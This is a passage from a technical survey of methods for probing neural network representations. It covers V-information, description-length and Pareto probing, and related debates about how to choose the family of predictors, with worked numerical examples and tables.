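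For linear regression, Xu and colleagues work out the whole bound, including the Rademacher term. The bound depends on the lengths of the input and label vectors but not on their number of dimensions. If inputs and labels have length at most 1, then with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.315 nats. V-information cannot exceed 0.5 nats in this setting, so the guarantee is still weak.

In practice, the estimates can be useful with far less data. Xu and colleagues generated artificial data from networks of 7 to 20 variables, each a vector of ten numbers, and used V-information to recover which variables were directly linked. In one simulation, about 100 samples were enough. This task is easier than measuring V-information accurately, because the method only has to find the tree of links with the highest total V-information. Estimators of mutual information made more mistakes at every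 sample size. Some also have known defects. For example, one can never return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a training batch.

### Why held-out estimates can be negative

The theorem applies to the lowest loss that any predictor in V achieves on the sample itself, which tends to underestimate H_V(Y | R). This minimum cannot exceed the sample loss of the predictor in V that is best for the whole distribution, and that loss equals H_V(Y | R) on average. Held-out loss tends to overestimate H_V(Y | R), because every predictor in V has an expected loss of at least H_V(Y | R) on fresh data, and a probe trained on a finite sample usually has a higher one.

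The difference can be large. Suppose each representation is 1,000 random numbers, the tags are independent coin flips, and there are 500 training examples. A linear probe can fit any labelling of the 500, so the estimate from the training examples is close to 1 bit, although the true V-information is 0. On held-out examples the probe's predictions are confident but right only half the time, so the estimate is far below zero. The theorem still holds because the probe family's Rademacher complexity is large at this sample size.

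The held-out procedure subtracts one overestimate from another, so the result can be too high or too low. In probing it is more often too low, because the blind forecast has fewer parameters to fit than the probe and its loss is usually overestimated by less. By a standard large-sample approximation, each free parameter adds about 1/(2N) nats to the expected held-out loss, where N is the number of training examples. This assumes that the family contains the true distribution and that the fit is not regularized. A linear probe that maps 1,000 numbers to 45 tags has about 44,000 free parameters, while the blind forecast has 44. With a million training examples, the probe's loss is about 0.03 bits too high and the blind forecast's is almost exact.

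The balance is less predictable when the blind predictor is also a large network. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5 once with the input and once without it. If the run without the input ends further from its optimum than the other, the estimate is too high. They use a threshold because an estimate can fall slightly above or below a true value of zero. Frey and Ethayarajh add that such estimates assume that the training and held-out data come from the same distribution, and that the trained model is the best in its family, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model.

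### Pointwise V-information

V-information is an average, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* breaks it down into a value for each example. Let g be the best blind predictor in the family and g′ the best predictor with access to the representation. The pointwise V-information of an example with representation r and label y is

PVI(r → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[r](y)

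This is the number of bits by which the representation reduces the loss on that example. Averaging it over the distribution gives V-information, and averaging it over held-out examples gives the estimate described above. Examples with higher values are easier for the family, and the probe is more likely to get them right.

The value for a single example can be negative, because optional ignorance only guarantees that the value is not negative on average. With R in the four-word language, the best probe gives "noun" a probability of 3/4 when C = 0. A noun in that context has a pointwise value of 1 − 0.415 = 0.585 bits, and a verb has 1 − 2 = −1 bit. When C = 1, the two values are swapped. Three in four examples have the positive value, so the average is 0.189 bits.

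Frey and Ethayarajh point out that the average over a subgroup is not its V-information, because the predictors were trained on a different distribution. Here, the values average −0.21 bits for w1 and w2, whose tags do not depend on the context, and 0.585 bits for the ambiguous words w3 and w4. A probe trained only on w1 and w2 would learn to ignore C, giving 0 bits, and one trained only on w3 and w4 would learn to rely on C completely, giving 1 bit. In their study of product listings on the marketplace Etsy, Frey and Ethayarajh trained separate models for each period.

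### How much data the predictor needs

V-information does not depend on how many examples a learner would need to find the best predictor. Hewitt and colleagues accept this because they regard training as a way to approximate that predictor and are not concerned with how efficiently it does so. But an engineer with few labels may prefer a representation from which a probe learns well from few examples, even if another representation would allow a lower loss with more labels.

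*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each input is a string of d random bits. The label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even, and the learner is not told the positions. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. If V contains every such odd-or-even rule as well as predictors that use the noisy copy, the string has the full 1 bit of V-information and the noisy copy has 0.53 bits. But a learner needs d linearly independent strings to identify the positions, so if d is 100, it needs at least 100 examples. With only 20 examples, the noisy copy gives better predictions.

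Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, report a related difference between whole language models. Two training checkpoints of OLMo both had 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same reinforcement learning, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Their measure, reachability, is the best expected performance that further training can achieve within a fixed budget, whereas V-information has no such budget.

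### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov's score also accounts for how hard the probe is to learn. They imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the representations of n words, but only the sender has the tags. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the tags, which is smaller when a probe predicts them well.

The receiver does not have the trained probe, so its cost must also enter the total. In the online code, the two sides agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, random seed and training algorithm. The sender transmits the first t₁ tags with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per tag if there are K tags. Both sides then train the same probe on these tags, and the sender uses its forecasts to encode the next block. They train again on everything sent so far, and continue until no tags remain. The total length is

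L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(tags in block i + 1)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total with each further block, reaching the whole dataset with the eleventh. A probe that needs many examples makes poor forecasts for the early blocks, which lengthens the code.

They applied this to ELMo and to the part-of-speech control task of Hewitt and Liang. The probe was a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting with low selectivity. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

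| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The code for the real tags on layer 1 is 53 times shorter than a uniform code, at about a tenth of a bit per word. On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the control code is much longer. Some of this difference in length would appear with any representation, because a word's control tag is random and no probe can predict it before that word has appeared in the training data, whereas a probe may infer a real tag from similar words.

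Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. It gave the same ordering of layers, with 163, 85 and 103 thousand bits for the real tags. Training with this code removes units that save fewer bits than they take to transmit. On the real tags, between 33 and 75 units remained at each of the last two stages of the probe, compared with 137 to 481 on the control tags.

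Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real tags, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length. On a larger corpus, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 95.7% when the weights above the word vectors were random. The online codes were 192 and 294 thousand bits long, respectively.

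Description length still depends on the choice of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. They regard it as a complement to V-information.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Whitney and colleagues object that description length also depends on the size of the dataset. They plot a probe's expected loss on new data against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing score is the height of this curve at one point, and description length is the area under it up to that point. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking by either score can change with the size of the dataset.

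This happened with ELMo. The table gives their results for part-of-speech tagging, with losses and code lengths in nats.

| ELMo layer | Loss, 461 examples | Code, 461 examples | Loss, 474,838 examples | Code, 474,838 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 | more than 474,838 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 474,838 |

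Layer 0 has the shortest code on the small dataset and the longest on the large one. The ranking by estimated V-information changes too. All three layers share the same label entropy, so a lower loss means a higher estimate, and layers 0 and 2 swap places as the dataset grows. V-information itself does not depend on dataset size, but an experimenter can only estimate it from a finite sample.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε instead. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples at which the expected loss falls to ε, as in the last column of the table. Their surplus description length adds up the loss above ε over the whole curve:

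SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. With ε = 0.1 it is 2,765 nats for layer 1, 7,070 for layer 2 and more than 40,883 for layer 0. On the small dataset no layer reaches the target, so both measures return only lower bounds, which warns the experimenter that it is too early to choose.

The ranking now depends on ε. In the example above, the noisy copy of the label can never bring the loss below 0.47 bits, so it ranks well ahead with a target of 0.5 bits but never reaches a target of 0.4. Whitney and colleagues see an advantage in making this choice explicit, and suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. They concede that ordinary held-out accuracy may be a reasonable guide when no more data will ever be available. They also concede that the results depend on the learning algorithm, and suggest combining several algorithms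 as a possible remedy. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* takes this approach with description length, switching between probes of different kinds instead of limiting their capacity.

The original form of surplus description length uses the lowest achievable loss as its target, but that loss is usually unknown. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) replaces this target with the test loss of the final model. The paper studies fine-tuning of language models, but the same calculation works for a probe. If 1,000 labels take 400 bits to encode during the first pass through the data, and the final model has a test loss of 0.25 bits per label, the excess description length is 400 − (1,000 × 0.25) = 150 bits.

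Computing this quantity requires only the training log and a test set. The result depends on the order of the examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several. They prove that the quantity is non-negative in expectation if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Overfitting can make it negative, because the amount subtracted grows if the final model has become worse at predicting new labels.

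A low excess description length can mean that the probe learned the task quickly or that it learned nothing. A linear probe on S, the encrypted representation, starts at a loss of 1 bit per label and cannot improve with training, so its excess description length is about zero. The final test loss needs to be reported with the score to distinguish the two cases.

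## Which predictors to allow

V-information can be defined for any family of predictors that satisfies optional ignorance, but the result can depend on the family chosen. For example, linear probes extract no information about the tag from S, the encrypted representation in the four-word language, while multilayer networks extract all of it. One way to avoid choosing a family is to allow every predictor, as Pimentel and colleagues in effect recommended in 2020.

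### The argument for the best probe

Their argument has three premises.

1. The purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property.
2. The more accurate the probe, the tighter the estimate.
3. The network never gives the same vector to two different words-in-context.

By the third premise, some function ψ recovers X, a sentence together with a position in it, from φ(X), the vector for the word at that position. For any property Y of the word, the data processing inequality then gives

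I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; φ(X)) ≥ I(Y; ψ(φ(X))) = I(Y; X)

All the terms are therefore equal, which is why they concluded that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the representation.

The claim about tighter estimates is correct for a single representation. But probing studies usually compare representations, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in mutual information. Basque was not the only language in which fastText came out ahead of BERT. For part-of-speech tags, BERT had the higher estimate in only five of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested. For dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, it did so in all eleven. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) keeps mutual information as the target but recommends using a randomised control to select probes instead of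 relying on log loss alone.

### Whether networks keep sentences apart

Injectivity, the premise that no two words-in-context share a vector, is an assumption about networks. Pimentel and colleagues argue that because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, a coincidence would be as unlikely as drawing the same number twice from a normal distribution. However, a trained network's vectors are not random draws, and several of its components, such as normalisation, do map different inputs to the same output.

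Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right, has zero probability of giving two different texts the same last-token vector if its weights are drawn at random. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. Some weights give the two texts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Gradient descent also has zero probability of moving the weights into that set. In about 5 billion comparisons between pairs of prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two with the same vector.

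The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. It also allows words in different sentences to have the same vector. A left-to-right model gives *love* the same vector in *Love is blind* and *Love your neighbour* because no words come before it in either sentence, although it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. No probe given only that vector can distinguish the two uses, so the vector contains less information about the part of speech than the sentence does.

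Pimentel and colleagues also ignore rounding. A vector with finitely many bits cannot distinguish infinitely many sentences, but it can have enough bits to distinguish those of ordinary length. Multilingual BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 32 bits each, while choosing 512 tokens, its longest input, from a vocabulary of 120,000 takes about 8,600 bits. The conclusion can also hold without injectivity, because giving two sentences the same vector loses no information about the tag if both sentences give the tag the same distribution. The premise is therefore plausible but unproven for BERT, though it is false for single words in a left-to-right model.

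Where it does hold, it holds both before and after training, so mutual information cannot measure what a network has learned. The information may also lie in tiny differences between representations. In the first layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two representations among those of 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless recovered text from such vectors. Their algorithm goes through the positions in order, and at each one it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the vector. Given the vectors of all the tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. A family of all predictors includes one that runs this algorithm, using its own copy of the network, and then applies the best possible tagger to the recovered text. *Language Model Memory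 and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, calling a model invertible if someone can find the inverse in practice.

### A family as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality, noting that equality depends on injectivity, but they reject the premise that probing should estimate mutual information. In their view, a researcher who chooses V is making a hypothesis about the form in which a representation stores a property. For a linear probe, the hypothesis is that the log-odds of the labels are weighted sums of the vector's components, plus a constant.

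This hypothesis fails completely for S. A different family first computes whether the two bits of S differ, then applies one weight and one bias. It has two parameters, one fewer than the linear probe, and extracts the full bit. Together, the two results show how S stores the tag, which a large multilayer probe would not show by itself. They also show that a simple predictor need not be linear. But the evidence would be weaker if the experimenter had tried hundreds of families and reported only the best one.

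Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the structural probe, which Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It tests whether the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree matches the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. Later researchers proposed other geometries, such as hyperbolic space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues instead that linearity in the original probe was a precaution to stop it from learning to parse, not a hypothesis under test.

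A low score counts against linearity if linearity is the hypothesis and the training went well, but if linearity is only a precaution, the score may just mean that the probe was too weak. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not name a correct family of predictors.

### Dependence on the observer

If the experimenter chooses V, the result describes an observer as well as a representation. It still isn't a matter of opinion, because V-information has a single value once V and the data distribution are fixed. Other ways of comparing representations also depend on an observer, though less openly. Almudévar and Ortega point out that standard similarity measures imply a predictive family through the transformations they ignore. Procrustes analysis, for example, allows rotating one representation onto another, while linear regression allows any linear map. None of this determines which family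 an experimenter should use.

One answer is to use the same family of predictors that the network uses. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) traces linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's argument that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. In a typical classifier, that layer is a linear map followed by a softmax, so a linear probe has the same form.

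The argument is weaker for earlier layers. The next layer usually begins with linear maps, but it then applies nonlinear functions, and many more layers follow. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes the assumption that a layer represents features linearly from the assumption that the next layer can access them linearly. A vector may be a sum of directions, one for each active feature, even if no linear map can recover every feature precisely, especially if there are more features than neurons.

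Whether networks store properties linearly is an empirical question. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) see no reason to assume that they do, since networks compute nonlinear functions, and cite several studies that found concepts stored nonlinearly. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez have been cited on both sides of the debate over simple and complex probes. The 2022 paper lists them among the advocates of complex probes, which can extract all the relevant information. Pimentel and colleagues had earlier credited them with the argument that simple probes may show whether information has a structure that later parts of a system can easily use.

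### Giving the probe the model's own architecture

The architectural bottleneck principle extends the argument about the final layer to other components. To measure how much information a component could extract, the experimenter should give the probe the same architecture as that component. V is then the set of functions the component could compute with any weights. This gives a linear probe for the final layer and other kinds of probe for other components.

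Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one for each word. The probe has the same form and size as a head but learns its own two matrices. It is trained to predict a sentence's dependency tree, which links one word to an artificial root and every other word to the word it depends on.

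The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. In *Dogs bark*, *dogs* depends on *bark*, and *bark* on the root. Suppose *bark* gives a weight of 0.8 to the root and 0.2 to *dogs*, while *dogs* gives 0.9 to *bark* and 0.1 to the root. The correct tree has a product of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The only other tree makes *dogs* the root word and has a product of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The correct tree therefore has a probability of 0.72/0.74, or 97%, and a log loss of 0.04 bits. Longer sentences have too many trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum directly.

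Pimentel and colleagues trained the attention probe on each layer of three models. They also used a deep network to estimate the mutual information between English sentences and their trees at 31.2 bits. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT (90% of that estimate), 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%). For BERT, the shortfall of 3.2 bits means that the probe typically gave the correct tree about a ninth of the probability that the deep network gave it.

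The probe could extract much less from an untrained model with BERT's architecture, a difference that mutual information would not have shown. The same pattern held in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. Making the two matrices equal, as in earlier structural probes, reduced the best English result to 23 bits, so a stricter family of predictors would have underestimated what a head could extract.

The percentages depend on the estimate of mutual information, which is a lower bound. If the true value is above 31.2 bits, the percentages are too high. Pimentel and colleagues also used the same estimate for all three models, relying on the 2020 argument that the value is the same for every contextual representation. The head has no bias terms, so it generally lacks optional ignorance and its V-information could be negative.

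The principle makes the choice of observer less arbitrary, but the experimenter still has to choose the component. A single head, a whole layer and all the remaining layers may give different results. The result is also only an upper bound on what the component actually extracts. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights that BERT's own heads compute, none of the heads produced anything closely resembling a syntax tree.

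### Limiting what the observer knows

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, call it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information. They limit the observer's data instead. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which has a set of possible models and a prior, meaning an initial distribution of belief over them. After seeing a dataset d, the agent updates its beliefs and makes forecasts with and without the representation. The Bayesian mutual information is

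I_θ(R → Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | R, d)

Each term is the expected log loss of the agent's forecast. The forecast reflects the agent's beliefs, but the expectation is over the true distribution, so an agent cannot gain information just by being confident.

One of their examples resembles the earlier case of a predictor misled by an unrelated random bit. Before seeing any data, an agent believes that nouns go with R = 1 and verbs with R = 0 two times in three. If nouns and verbs are equally likely, the agent's average loss is 1 bit without R and 1.085 bits with it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Averaging over the agent's own beliefs instead would give +0.082 bits, although R is useless.

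Under certain technical conditions, as the dataset grows, the value approaches the mutual information if one of the agent's models is the true distribution, and the V-information of the set of models if none is. Description length and surplus description length also take the amount of data into account, but both grow without limit.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this value against the amount of data in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English part-of-speech tagging, information was easier to extract from ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. The value for random word vectors slowly approached that for fastText as the data increased, as the theory predicts for two representations that both identify the word. When there was little data for labelling dependency links, the value was positive for fastText but negative for the BERT-type representations, because the probe overfitted their many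 dimensions.

These results depend on the prior as well as on the representation, particularly when data are scarce. The probe also only approximated a Bayesian agent, since it used the single most probable set of weights instead of averaging over all possible sets. Even so, the learning curves distinguish representations that would have the same value with unlimited data, without requiring a weak probe.

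### When the maps are unrestricted

All these methods read a network's states without changing them. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by changing the states and measuring the effect on the output. Sutter and colleagues show that it too becomes uninformative without a restricted family of functions.

One task is to complete texts such as *Anna and Ben were at the market. Ben gave a pear to*, where the answer is *Anna*. A candidate algorithm records in one variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, the experimenter trains an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's vector into new components, some of which stand for the variable. The experimenter then replaces those components with the ones from a text in which the first-named person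 gives, converts the vector back, and runs the rest of the network. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to *Ben*. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

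- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network's parts can be matched, in order, to the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest why such a map exists. Each state identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. Every output can be reached from some state, so the map can also send each altered vector to a state that gives the desired answer. As in the 2020 argument, injectivity and unlimited functions together guarantee the result.

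The assumption about outputs can fail if a network has too few dimensions to produce all of them, although Sutter and colleagues think this is rare in practice. They prove injectivity only for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic. In experiments, however, they found near-perfect alignments even where the last assumption was false. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm aligned almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment at every checkpoint, including the first. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

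The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues compare its map to extreme overfitting. The learned map had low accuracy on test texts with names absent from training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some spurious alignments, even if the family is very flexible. But on ordinary held-out texts, the maps worked well for random networks too.

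Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the results for linear maps support the view that the network stores the variable linearly, but they say they cannot formally justify it. Even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself. They suggest using only linear maps if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, the experimenter has to examine how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map, as Pareto probing does for probes.

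## Pareto probing: how the frontier is built

An experimenter can train probes of many complexities on the same representation, instead of choosing a single family of probes, and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) recommended this in *Pareto Probing* because they considered accuracy and simplicity each a poor goal on its own.

Three of the four authors had worked on the earlier 2020 paper, in which Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe. That paper had also concluded that a perfect probe reveals nothing about the representation, and they now took this as a reason not to choose probes by accuracy alone. They added that looking for the most accurate probe is the same as doing ordinary research on taggers.

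Choosing probes by simplicity alone can make one-hot vectors look better than BERT's representations. In part-of-speech tagging, the word's identity is the most useful single fact, and a very simple probe can use little else. One-hot vectors encode that identity directly, so the probe does better with them. Pimentel and colleagues found this in their experiments and thought it absurd to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar. In the extreme case, the simplest linear probe has only zero weights, so it makes the same predictions for every representation.

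### From many probes to one frontier

A probe is Pareto optimal within a set of probes if no other probe in the set is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. Building it takes five steps.

1. Choose a type of probe and a measure of complexity.
2. Train many probes on the same representation, restraining some more than others.
3. Compute each probe's complexity and its accuracy on held-out examples.
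4. Discard every probe for which another is both simpler and more accurate.
5. Plot the remaining probes in order of complexity.

Suppose five probes on a representation P have complexities of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and accuracies of 0.30, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.75. The probes at 0.5 and 0.8 are more complex than the one at 0.2 but less accurate, so the frontier consists of the other three.

For each combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 linear probes with a penalty on large weights, 50 with a limit on rank, and 50 multilayer perceptrons. The perceptrons had zero to five hidden layers, with 32 to 1,024 units in the first, and those with no hidden layers were linear probes.

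Step 4 tends to make the frontier slightly too high, because it keeps whichever probes happened to do best on the held-out examples. If 50 probes each had a true accuracy of 90% and we tested each on its own sample of 1,000 words, the best would score about 92% on average. The effect is smaller if the probes share the same test words. Scoring the selected probes again on fresh data would remove this bias.

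### The area under the frontier

One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every complexity. If the frontiers cross, one representation is better for simple probes and the other for complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues proposed summarising each frontier by its Pareto hypervolume, the area under it up to a fixed maximum complexity.

The term "hypervolume" comes from optimisation with several goals. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) defines it as the region that a frontier dominates, bounded by a reference point. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) requires this point to be worse than every attainable result on every goal. For probes, the point is an accuracy of zero at the maximum complexity. A complexity measure with no upper limit needs a cap, because the area would otherwise be infinite.

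We can compare P with a second representation, Q. The table shows the best accuracy available at or below each complexity.

| Complexity | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Between two probes on the frontier, the best available accuracy is that of the simpler one, so each frontier is a series of steps. Up to a complexity of 1, the areas are

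P: (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.62

Q: (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.85) = 0.60

P is ahead. Now suppose the cap is 2, and we divide the areas by 2 to keep them between 0 and 1. No probe has changed, but each frontier now continues at its final height for another unit:

P: (0.62 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.685

Q: (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75

Q is now ahead, because the higher cap gives more weight to complex probes. The ranking also depends on how we connect the points. With straight lines instead of steps and a cap of 1, the areas are 0.68 for P and 0.70 for Q. Straight lines would be appropriate if the experimenter could choose between two probes at random and count their average complexity. Training more probes shrinks the gaps between points, so the choice between steps and straight lines becomes less important, but the cap doesn't.

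For their two simpler tasks, Pimentel and colleagues capped the nuclear norm, their first measure of complexity, at 400 and divided the area by the cap. Some of their English probes had norms in the thousands. They recommended showing the curves alongside the hypervolumes, because reporting hypervolumes alone again reduces the analysis to a single number. A frontier that is above another everywhere has the larger hypervolume under any cap, so the choice of cap can only affect the order of representations whose frontiers cross.

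### Nuclear norm and rank

The first two measures of complexity apply to linear probes and depend on the weight matrix W, which has one row for each label and one column for each component of the vector. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The rank of W is the number of singular values that are not zero. The nuclear norm is their sum:

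‖W‖_* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

A matrix with singular values of 3 and 4 therefore has a rank of 2 and a nuclear norm of 7.

To restrain the nuclear norm, Pimentel and colleagues added it to the training loss:

−Σ log p(yᵢ | rᵢ) + λ‖W‖_*

Here rᵢ and yᵢ are the representation and label of the i-th training example. A larger λ penalizes large weights more heavily. The experiments used λ = 0 and values from about 0.001 to 8.

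To limit the rank of W to k, they wrote it as a product AB, where B reduces the vector to k numbers and A computes each label's score from them. The penalty makes training favour probes with a small norm but, unlike the rank limit, doesn't exclude any.

Rank is a coarse measure because it must be a whole number no larger than the number of labels. For this reason, *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), a paper on a probing tool called Probe-Ably, prefers the nuclear norm except when there are many labels. The four-word language has only two tags, and the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores, so every linear probe is equivalent to one of rank 0 or 1. With a bias, a rank of 1 is enough for the best accuracy on each of B, R and BR, so rank shows no difference in the complexity they require.

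Pimentel and colleagues also related their penalty to description length, with the penalty as the cost of transmitting the weights. This interpretation requires a prior over weight matrices. They proposed

p(W) ∝ exp(−(λ/2) ‖W‖_*²)

and called it mathematically equivalent to a matrix normal distribution. Their derivation equates ‖W‖_*² with the trace of WᵀW, but the trace is the sum of the squared singular values, also known as the squared Frobenius norm, while ‖W‖_*² is the square of their sum. For singular values of 3 and 4, the trace is 25 and the squared nuclear norm is 49. The two are equal only if W has at most one non-zero singular value. The mistake is in both the original and the revised version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics.

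A normal prior would penalise the squared Frobenius norm, which is ordinary weight decay. It would penalise the matrix with singular values of 3 and 4 the same as one whose only nonzero singular value is 5, although their nuclear norms are 7 and 5. The prior that matches the training loss is proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖_*). The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the training loss uses the nuclear norm directly.

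Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that whenever a measure needs a prior, a researcher could choose one that favours particular probes. This was one reason they added two measures that need no prior.

### Memorising shuffled labels

Nuclear norm and rank can't place a linear probe and a deep perceptron on the same scale. Researchers have used cruder measures for perceptrons, such as the parameter count in Probe-Ably. *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022) uses Probe-Ably to train 50 probes of varied complexity, but describes the measure as the size of the hidden layers.

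Pimentel and colleagues instead measured how well a probe can memorise. They shuffled the labels across the training set, trained a probe of the same design on the shuffled labels, and used its training accuracy as the measure of complexity. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had used a similar test in 2017 to study how much image classifiers can memorise. Pimentel and colleagues' measure resembles the Rademacher complexity in the error bound of Xu and colleagues.

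The fourth measure shuffles the words as well. The language model then processes random sequences of words, and the probe must memorise random labels for the resulting vectors. Neural networks memorise more easily when their inputs have structure, so the difference between the two measures shows how much a type of probe uses the structure of real sentences. Shuffling the words doesn't change word-level representations such as fastText, so Pimentel and colleagues used this measure only for contextual models.

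Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give every occurrence of *table* the same random label. For both measures, Pimentel and colleagues instead shuffled labels between individual occurrences, so *table* might be labelled a verb in one sentence and an adverb in the next. They measured accuracy on the training set rather than a test set because shuffled labels follow no rule that would help with new examples. They used the result as one axis of a graph instead of subtracting it from accuracy on the real task.

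With per-token shuffling, a probe on word-level vectors can't memorise the different labels given to the same word. Suppose *table* occurs 100 times in the training set, and its most common label after shuffling is "noun", which it gets 30 times. A probe on fastText receives the same vector each time and must give the same answer, so it can fit at most 30 of the labels, however large it is. BERT can give each occurrence a different vector, so a large enough probe can memorise all 100.

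The same perceptron can therefore count as simple on fastText and complex on BERT, which puts fastText's probes further left on the graph. If the two probes are equally accurate on the real task, the one on fastText adds more to the hypervolume.

For the encrypted representation S, measuring complexity by how well a probe fits shuffled labels gives a linear probe and a multilayer network nearly the same complexity, even though S has 1 bit of V-information for multilayer networks and none for linear probes. S has only four possible values, and in a large shuffled corpus about half the occurrences of each value are labelled as nouns, so both probes can fit only about 50% of the labels.

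Memorisation measures still have practical advantages. They require no change to how the probe is trained on the real task, and Pimentel and colleagues report that they run much faster than methods that penalise the weights. They also let researchers plot different kinds of probe on one graph, which can test assumptions about how a representation stores information.

### The frontier as a V-information curve

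With log loss in place of accuracy, the frontier can show V-information as a function of complexity. Let V_c be the family of linear probes with a free bias and a nuclear norm of at most c. The bias doesn't count towards the norm. Increasing c only adds probes, so each family contains all the smaller ones. Every V_c satisfies optional ignorance, because a probe can ignore its input by setting W = 0, which has a norm of zero. The blind V-entropy is therefore H(Y) for every c, and

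I_{V_c}(R → Y) = H(Y) − H_{V_c}(Y | R)

By monotonicity, the second term can't rise as c increases, so V-information never falls along the curve.

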